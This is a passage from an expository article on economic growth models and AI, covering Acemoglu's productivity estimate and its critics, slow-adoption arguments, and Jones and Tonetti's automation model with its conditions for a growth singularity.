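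Philippon returned to the question with co-authors in *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026). They score ten-year forecasts of US productivity by the probability each model gave to the actual outcome, which addresses the complaint about likelihoods. The data before 1960 do not settle which model is better. By 2022 the additive model has a probability close to 1, even for someone who strongly favoured the exponential model in 1890. In their main comparison, they still assume that shocks in the exponential model have a constant percentage size, so the comparison does not address the point about volatility. They also concede that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less sharply than an exponential.

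The additive model does not account for the growth in the number of researchers. In the idea production function, a fixed number of researchers produces constant increments if β is 1. But the number of researchers grew many times over, and if β and λ were both 1, the increments should have become many times larger too. Constant increments from a growing research force mean that β is well above 1 or λ is very low. Philippon acknowledges the problem and mentions strongly diminishing returns to research as one solution. His evidence is therefore compatible with ideas getting harder to find, although he cites Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who object that Bloom's conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each chip researcher does add far more transistors a year than in the 1970s, but the semi-endogenous forecast depends only on the number of researchers needed to maintain a given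 percentage growth rate, which rose 18-fold.

For the question of a singularity, the jumps between periods of linear growth matter more than the linear growth itself. Around 1930, after industry had adopted electricity on a large scale, the yearly increment in the US more than tripled. The additive model does not predict when such a jump will come or how large it will be. Philippon thought that exponential growth in services was nearly impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

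### When AI does the research

All the forecasts above assume that people do the research, but L can also count AI researchers.

In the simplest case, suppose AI multiplies research effort by 100 once, and the number of researchers, human and artificial, then goes back to growing at its old rate. With λ at 1, productivity growth would jump from 1% a year to 100%, then fade as the easier discoveries ran out. With r at 0.32, productivity would end up 100^0.32, or 4.4, times higher than it would otherwise have been. The long-run growth rate would be the same as before, so the economy would have a burst of explosive growth but no singularity.

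If the number of AI researchers keeps doubling every year, productivity grows by a factor of 2^0.32, or 25%, each year. If capital has its usual weight of about 0.3 in production, output grows by about 37% a year once investment has caught up. This growth would be explosive but still exponential, and it would last as long as the doubling does. If the number of researchers instead doubles every five years, output grows by 6.5% a year.

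In both cases someone decides from outside how many AI researchers there are. The feedback loop appears when firms pay for them out of output. As in the previous section, let f be the weight of machines (AI included) in research and s their weight in production, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Write y for long-run growth in income per person. Machines end up growing as fast as total output, at y + n, and people grow at n, so research effort grows at fy + n. The semi-endogenous rule turns this into productivity growth of r(fy + n). Accumulating capital magnifies productivity growth by 1/(1−s), so that y = r(fy + n)/(1−s). Solving for y gives

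y = rn / (1 − s − rf)

When f is 0, this is the ordinary semi-endogenous result, including capital's contribution. As machines take over more of the work, the denominator shrinks and growth speeds up. When the denominator falls below zero, the economy meets the previous section's condition for acceleration and no steady rate exists. The table uses an r of 0.32 and population growth of 1% a year.

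| Machines' weight in research (f) | Machines' weight in production (s) | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 1 | above 0.68 | Accelerates to a singularity |

Automating all research while production stays as it is hardly changes the long-run growth rate, because an r of 0.32 is too low for research to sustain itself and the rest of the economy adds little. Automating production as well makes a great difference. The 0.68 in the last row is the threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu derive for an economy in which AI replaces all labour. They point out that it leaves plenty of room for diminishing returns. If machines do all the work and doubling them doubles output, s is 1, and growth still accelerates even if land or other fixed inputs reduce s to 0.7.

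These results depend heavily on r. The value of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and r may be higher or lower in AI research itself. The results also depend on n, which is zero if the human population stops growing. Long-run growth is then also zero in every row except the last, unless something else raises research effort. Partial automation only delays stagnation in that case, and steady growth, which the model was built to explain, is possible only if 1 − s − rf is exactly zero.

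Erdil and Besiroglu treat the model's success with past data as fairly strong evidence that AI able to replace workers would produce explosive growth. They allow that other theories, such as those that put institutions first, give less reason to think that more workers or researchers would be enough. Charles Jones, the main developer of the semi-endogenous model, also leaves open the possibility of an acceleration. His 2021 paper lists AI that replaces researchers among the forces that could offset the slowdown. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, although he expects hard-to-automate tasks to delay most of the gain. A sceptic who accepts the model therefore needs evidence from outside the equation that f, s or r will stay low.

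## Small gains and slow adoption

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, expects AI to take over about 5% of the work in the US economy within ten years and to raise output by 1% to 1.5%. If he is right, the weights of machines in research and production (f and s in the previous section) will hardly change this decade, and the feedback loop will not start. He first based his forecast on a short calculation about what AI can do, but it now depends more on a historical argument about how slowly firms adopt new technology.

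### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for converting savings on particular tasks into a gain for the whole economy. If tasks that make up 10% of GDP become 5% cheaper to do, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. The rule works for small changes and requires only the affected tasks' share of GDP and the average saving on them.

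Acemoglu splits these two quantities into four inputs:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of cost

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could speed up considerably. He sets it at 20%, based on 2023 work by Eloundou and colleagues. Using AI for exposed tasks is not always profitable, so he multiplies by 23%, the share of computer-vision tasks for which Svanberg and colleagues found AI cheaper than people at current costs. That leaves 4.6% of GDP.

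For the saving on each task, he averages two experiments. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40% among professionals using ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14% among customer service staff, which gives 27%. But AI saves only the labour in a task, and the task still needs offices and equipment. Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying everything gives

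0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu's estimate is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even that is too high, because the experiments covered fairly simple tasks and AI will probably save less on complicated ones. With this correction the gain is below 0.53%, according to Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026). His estimate has barely changed since. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that he now expects about 0.55%, with a rise in GDP of 1% or 1.5%.

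### A tenfold difference from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. The last column below shows what Acemoglu would have found if he had changed only one of his four inputs.

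| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

No single input explains the gap. Tripling the exposed share contributes the most, but that change also has the weakest support. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% share from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks involved. Studies that rated tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to measure exposure, which better AI would not settle.

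They have a better case on profitability. Acemoglu's 23% holds only if AI gets no cheaper for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that if costs fell 22% a year, roughly as fast as computing costs had been falling, AI would be profitable for about half of the exposed tasks within a decade. If costs fell 50% a year, the figure would be about 80%.

The higher saving per task comes from adding a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left it out because it tested a very narrow task. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest.

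They also estimated AI's effect without these inputs, by comparing it with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when electricity spread through industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom around 2000. If AI is comparable, it should add roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points. Growth fell back in both cases once the technology had spread, and they expect the same to happen with AI's effect on the production of goods and services.

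### Newer systems and newer estimates

Of the four inputs, the exposed share is the most out of date. Eloundou and colleagues made their judgement before AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision, were of much practical use. Acemoglu acknowledged "an acceleration" around the end of 2025 and said that agents were much better at coding and simple cognitive tasks, in remarks to the Washington Post quoted by MIT News.

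The experiments behind the saving per task are just as old, but newer systems may not have increased the saving as much. Acemoglu points out that engineers spend a lot of time debugging AI-written code. Labour's share of cost describes the economy, so better models don't change it directly.

In a 2026 essay, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, he keeps the forecast but gives a different reason for it. He estimates that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. Based on how electricity and computers spread, he expects firms to automate a quarter of those tasks within ten years, or 5% of all work. This is almost the same as the 4.6% in his paper, but he has replaced the estimate of profitability with a guess about the speed of adoption, so falling AI prices don't undermine the forecast.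 He calls it "no more than a guesstimate", as Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports, and concedes that models have improved faster than he expected.

Other economists get higher numbers. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD extend Acemoglu's method and get 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, according to their abstract as reproduced on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025). The widest range comes from Korinek, Charles Jones (whose semi-endogenous model the previous section described) and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic. The paper sets out three scenarios for 2030 and does not present any of them as a forecast. The GDP figures in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the other rows come from MIT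 Stone Center's comparison.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which firms use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

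The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, but it takes six years instead of ten. The extreme scenario affects the same 30% of work as Aghion and Bunel's calculation (60% times 50%), but TFP rises about three times as fast because the gain on each task is larger and the period is shorter. The number of years is in effect a fifth input, which the original formula does not explain.

### A fixed list of tasks

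A more basic problem is that the calculation starts with a list of tasks AI can do and gives each a single saving. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Acemoglu dismisses other sources of growth without good arguments. AI can improve work that machines already do, for example by finding a better search algorithm that runs on the same computers. It can also lead to new tasks, as computers led to programming. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimate also leaves out the use of AI to produce ideas, and say it may therefore be a lower bound.

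These omissions matter much more for a singularity than for the next ten years. If AI could do every task in the economy, firms found it profitable everywhere, and labour costs fell to zero, the first three inputs would all be 100%. Acemoglu's formula would then give a TFP gain of 53.5% over the decade, or 4.4% a year. No possible set of inputs produces growth of 30% a year. This ceiling comes from the approximation, because Hulten's theorem is about small changes and eliminating all labour costs is a large one, so the formula can't be used as evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

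*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, a growth model from Epoch AI, in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. This is much faster growth than Acemoglu's formula predicts for a similar share of tasks. The results differ because AI makes a task cheaper only once in Acemoglu's formula, while firms in GATE keep adding AI workers to the tasks AI can do, so output continues to rise even if AI doesn't become able to do more tasks.

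Potlogea and Ho consider GATE's default predictions, such as 23% growth in 2027, far too aggressive. They added obstacles to the model, including uncertainty among investors and the extreme assumption that workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. This result seriously challenges the view that growth will stay low if AI can automate only some tasks. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because the model assumes that businesses use AI for a task as soon as it is capable of doing it.

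### Why adoption might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest argument that AI's economic effects will be delayed in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A model can improve greatly on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, without much change in products or in how people work.

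They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals bought. It had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. They also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Acemoglu's version of the argument starts from the range of tasks within a job. In an example reported by Infobae, an X-ray technician also takes medical histories, organises records and talks to other staff. AI that processes the images does not replace the technician, and the hospital has to rearrange the remaining work before it saves much.

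Economists often cite electricity as a precedent for AI. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with an electric motor changed little. Productivity rose about thirty years after the invention, when each machine got its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory floor. Acemoglu concludes that AI will take a long time to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel apply the same thirty-year lag but count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive within the next few years. The analogy supports the idea of a delay but doesn't help much in predicting when it will end.

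In their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how such a delay appears in the statistics. A firm whose 100 employees produce 100 units a year might ask ten of them to redesign its operations around AI, reducing output to 90. Official statistics would record a 10% fall in productivity, because they count the ten people's pay but not the better organisation they are building. If everyone is 15% more productive once the ten return to their usual work, the firm would produce 115 units. The statistics would then show a 28% jump, which exaggerates the improvement. On a graph, measured productivity would dip and then climb, roughly like a letter J.

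Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 16% higher than official figures showed, once they counted this kind of hidden investment in computers and software. The J-curve makes it hard to argue from current data that AI's gains will stay small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small, which is consistent with both Acemoglu's prediction and a later boom. The J-curve doesn't show that a boom is coming either, because a firm that reorganises badly gets the early fall in measured productivity without the later rise.

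Economists can expect AI itself to improve very quickly and still expect slow adoption. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4% to 5%, because technology takes time to affect GDP. Even that baseline would be enormous by recent standards and is far more than Acemoglu expects. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

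Their position fits *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since limited their thesis. Late in 2025 they published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", roughly a system able to do all the cognitive work that people do, and that such a system would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. The slow-adoption argument is therefore strongest for AI that still needs people to do some of the cognitive work.

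### Clancy and Besiroglu on fully capable AI

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu consider what would happen if AI could perform most or all human tasks. Clancy was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, where Davidson had written his report on explosive growth, but he was giving his own opinion. Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch, and the same year he wrote the paper with Erdil that earlier sections drew on. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. In practice they discussed growth of about 20% a year, which is below the 30% threshold used elsewhere in the wider debate.

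Clancy put the chance of explosive growth given such AI at 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Clancy's main evidence came from the twentieth century, when machines took over the work of dockers, assembly workers and human calculators, and the people they displaced moved to other jobs. As economies grew richer, they had more reason to automate the remaining work and spent more on research, but growth stayed near 2%. He illustrated this with a simple model in which machines take over 1% of research tasks each year while the remaining tasks become 1% harder. The extra people available for those tasks exactly offset the added difficulty, so growth is steady. For growth to accelerate, automation has to speed up or reach every task.

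Besiroglu agreed, and expected AI to do it. Earlier machines each automated a small piece of production and required expensive changes around them, while an AI that can do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once. Its main input, computing power, also grows with investment. He thought automation could raise output ten to a hundredfold even if a quarter of tasks could not be automated.

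The formula for substitution between tasks provides a check on that claim. If everyone moves to the quarter of tasks that AI can't do, those tasks get four times as many people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and an unlimited number of AI workers, output rises at most sixteenfold, which is near the bottom of Besiroglu's range. The growth rate depends on how long the change takes. A sixteenfold rise works out to 32% a year over ten years, just under 10% over thirty years, and 2.8% over a century, which would be similar to past growth.

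Clancy expected a long transition because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Most work involves the physical world, and robots may lag behind. Some jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from. Even very capable researchers must wait for crops to grow and diseases to progress. Audiences want human performers, voters may insist on human judges, and new drugs need trials. In advertising and politics, better AI on one side may only cancel out better AI on the other. He didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he expected them to add up. Industries without these bottlenecks might progress explosively, and their products might then become so cheap that they hardly counted in GDP.

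Besiroglu answered many of these objections. A company with plenty of resources could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of redesigning one after each failure, and simulations could replace some experiments. Regulation might hold, but the money at stake would create enormous pressure to remove it, and a ban would be hard to enforce because the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. A scarce material would matter only if it were essential, had no substitute and could not be produced in much larger quantities.

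Clancy replied that all this was speculative, and that explosive growth needed too many of these guesses to be right. He also distrusted economic models applied so far outside past experience. His own list of bottlenecks has a similar weakness, because he didn't estimate how long any of them would last, and a ten-year delay has very different consequences from a hundred-year one.

Besiroglu ended less confident than he began, saying that any probability from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy did not revise his own probability, and suggested they talk again once GDP per person had tripled, which takes about six years at 20% growth and 55 years at 2%.

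## Growth held back by tasks that machines cannot yet do

Clancy could list bottlenecks but not say how long any would last. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have tried to estimate this from seventy years of American data. They expect AI to speed up growth, and perhaps eventually to make it explode. But if automation continues as it has in the past, in their model growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, because people still do some essential tasks and get better at them slowly.

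### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the composer was alive. Factory workers had become many times more productive in the meantime, and their wages had risen. Musicians' pay had to rise too to keep enough people in music, so concerts became more and more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this the cost disease. It also affects teaching, nursing and other work in which output per hour rises slowly.

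The cost disease slows the whole economy if cheap goods are a poor substitute for the expensive service. Suppose an economy splits its spending equally between two tasks, and productivity rises by 5% a year in one but never rises in the other. Overall productivity grows by 2.5% a year at first. But if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the tasks is 0.5, spending shifts towards the one that never improves. After 50 years the improving task accounts for 23% of spending, and overall growth has fallen to 1.1% a year. After a century growth is 0.4%, although the improving task is more than a hundred times as productive as at the start.

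Growth can continue in such an economy only if more tasks start to improve quickly, which automation achieves by moving tasks from people to machines. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Their model takes the pace of automation as given. Automation spreads the existing machines more thinly across tasks, but it also concentrates workers on the tasks that remain. They also noted that growth could explode if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

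Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) extended the model to machines that keep improving. Automation raises the share of national income that goes to the owners of machines, while cheaper machines lower it. These two effects can balance, which would explain how an economy can automate for generations and still grow at a steady rate.

### The gain from perfecting some tasks

These papers showed what could happen in theory. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on it. Their production function extends the earlier two-task formula to a continuous range of tasks, with the index i running from 0 to 1:

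Y = Z (∫ αᵢ Yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance, and Z stands for other influences on productivity, such as better products. Machines or people can do each task:

Yᵢ = mᵢKᵢ + hᵢLᵢ

Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and mᵢ and hᵢ are the output of one machine and one worker. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1 (Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3), so any task can be a weak link that limits total output.

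In this model, new kinds of work are new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now do it with a satellite-guided tractor.

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some of the tasks. Call the combined output of those tasks Y₁ and that of the rest Y₂, so that

Y^ρ = a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals that group's share of costs. If the tasks AI perfects make up a share s of costs, the second term equals (1 − s)Y^ρ. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the first term shrinks to zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. Only the second term is left, and solving for the new level of output gives

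new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that, or one third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that an AI could do remotely. The last row covers the case where almost no tasks are left for people.

| Share of GDP that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
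|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times current output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Infinitely good software would therefore make the country about 1% or 2% richer. With a σ of 0.3, even perfecting all cognitive work would add less to output than ten years of ordinary growth at 2% a year.

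The formula keeps everyone else's work unchanged, so it leaves out the gain from moving workers to other jobs. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take up the remaining jobs. With twice as many workers in those jobs and the same number of machines, output would rise by 48% instead of 19% at a σ of 0.3, and would double at a σ of 0.5. New investment would add more. The one-off gain is still finite, but the published figures are closer to a lower limit than to a forecast.

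Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggested that AI's most important economic effect may be to change the pace of innovation. In his model, the tasks AI can't do limit the gain in research too. If AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up half the cost of research, the flow of new ideas would double at a σ of 0.5 and rise by 35% at a σ of 0.3. If that work made up 90% of the cost, the flow would rise tenfold at a σ of 0.5 and 2.7-fold at a σ of 0.3. Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

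### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti looked for weak links in the historical record. Their accounting divides TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus the other influences in Z. The gap is the difference between how fast machines improve at the tasks they do and how fast people improve at theirs. For US private business since 1950, capital's share averaged 0.35, and the result is

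1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

On these figures, nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people.

The equation has no separate term for automation. A firm replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Automation's contribution to growth can therefore be zero or very large, depending on how much of the later improvement one credits to it.

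Statistics exist for TFP growth and capital's share, but not for the baseline or the gap. To separate the baseline from the gap, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast firms had automated. The overall productivity of labour grew by 2.3% a year, but that figure includes the effect of concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If firms automate a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1 − σ) to annual growth. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it adds 2.4%, which leaves a baseline slightly below zero.

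The baseline of −0.1% is an upper limit, and the gap of 3.6 points is a lower limit. Both limits assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as complicated mathematics, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing, which people find easy, are hard for machines.

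Nobody had a record of which tasks firms had automated and when, so the estimates come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed essential tasks in each industry that existed in 1950 and that a person could do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The average share of tasks automated in private business was an estimated 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

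Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". No human researchers repeated the ratings, and there are no margins of error yet. (The printed instructions for the car industry ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which looks like a remnant of the agriculture version.)

They then asked how productivity would have grown if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, again because of the cost disease. As machines got better at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and further improvements would hardly have raised productivity. In the industry estimates, where the freeze starts in 1987, the loss is at least 20% of TFP growth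 in computers, 50% in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles.

The 87% figure is based on the assumption that engineers would have improved machines just as fast even if nobody had been able to use them for anything new. The paper concedes that research would presumably have gone elsewhere in that case.

The table shows how the results for private business change with different assumptions.

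| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Gap between machines and people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by a freeze in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure given |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. The last column, which weakens the result most, assumes that ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. In that case, the evidence that machines improve much faster than people almost disappears for the economy as a whole, and the minimum gap in software is negative. These are lower limits, so the true gap could still be large, but the method would no longer show it. The main historical result therefore depends at least as much on ChatGPT's ratings as on σ.

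### Simulating the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The idea production function generates new knowledge, with λ at 1 and β at 3, so the returns to research, r, are one third. A fixed share of output pays for research. As knowledge grows, people improve a little and machines improve a lot, so firms automate more tasks, output rises and more money goes to research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

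They start the simulation in 2020 and run it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950. In the second, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure the authors chose by introspection.

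| | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | More than 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite at about this date, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The model's predictions also depend on what happens to the last human tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in a singularity. If people keep 3% of tasks for ever, growth finally falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the baseline case, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If past patterns continue, these three futures look almost the same for 75 years, so it would be hard to distinguish them using current data.

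The computer scenario starts from growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate. The US economy has not grown that fast, so 2060 would not be a prediction even if all machines began to improve like computers tomorrow. A later start would push the date beyond 2060.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a reassuring conclusion from Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which is that AI can improve very rapidly and still add only modestly to growth in the medium term. This conclusion fits the simulation in which past patterns continue, but not the one in which growth approaches 10% by 2040. In slides from May 2026, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also presents a gloomier possibility, in which electricity, computers and the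 internet kept growth from falling below 2%, and AI is just the latest invention to do so.

### When the model explodes

Whether growth explodes in the baseline case depends on a single number, Φ, which measures the strength of the whole feedback loop:

Φ = r × (θₕ + θₘ × s/(1 − s))

Here, s is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. θₕ and θₘ are the percentages by which people and machines improve when knowledge increases by 1%.

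To see where the formula comes from, suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually adds r per cent to knowledge. Each 1% increase in knowledge makes people θₕ per cent more productive and machines θₘ per cent more productive. Improvements in machines count in proportion to s, and dividing by 1 − s allows for the extra machines that higher output pays for. By the end of the round, output per person has risen by a further Φ per cent. If Φ is below 1, each round adds less than the last and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round adds more and growth accelerates to a singularity.

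When past patterns continue, θₕ is 0.5 and θₘ is 4.13, and

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95

When all machines improve like computers, θₘ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

When Φ is below 1, the long-run growth rate of income per person is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If n is 1% and Φ is 0.95, this gives 19% a year. So even the slow simulation eventually leads to growth far above anything in history, though well after 2100. It takes so long because each round of feedback is only slightly weaker than the last, so the first ten rounds produce only about 40% of the total effect.

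The explosive simulation also takes longer to reach a singularity than its Φ would imply. If output followed a simple hyperbolic curve, Φ − 1 would replace B in the formula for the time to infinity, and the singularity would arrive after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because much of the economy still depends on people when the simulation starts, and fast-improving machines can't raise output very far until firms have automated most of that work.

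A value of 0.95 is very close to the boundary. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate way to calculate Φ from data:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + x/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output

With growth of 0.5% in human productivity, 1.7% for x and 3% for total output, the answer is about 1. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives 1.3, which means a singularity. Halving x, as in the robustness check, gives 0.57 and long-run growth of only 1.3% a year. Both changes are well within the uncertainty about these numbers, so we can't tell from the model whether growth would ever explode if automation continued as before.

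An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, shows this. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and reported feedback strong enough to cross the boundary.

| | Version 0.3 (January 2026) | Version 0.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gap between machines and people, at least | 5 points | 3 points |
| TFP growth lost by a freeze in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% |
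| Extra income per person by 2060 if past patterns continue | 19% | 13% |

The outlook to 2060 hardly changed, even though the long-run outcome did. This supports the authors' claim that growth would accelerate slowly, at least if machines improve as they have in the past. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of the authors' February seminar, Balsinde (2026) puts infinite income about two centuries away if machines eventually do everything. The date of about 2060 comes from the computer scenario in version 0.4, so the timing depends far more on how fast machines improve than on the change in σ.

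All the results above come from version 0.4 unless otherwise stated, and its title page warns that they may change. Charles Jones's May slides show slightly faster growth. For the computer scenario, the March graph marks growth rates of 4.2%, 6.1% and 9.6%, while the graph in the slides marks 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%. For the scenario in which past patterns continue, the last rate marked is 3% instead of 2.9%.

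### The evidence on σ

Economists have not measured σ between the tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, but they have measured the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour many times. Gechert and colleagues (2022) reviewed this literature and found a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Alwyn Young (2025) found 0.4 to 0.5.

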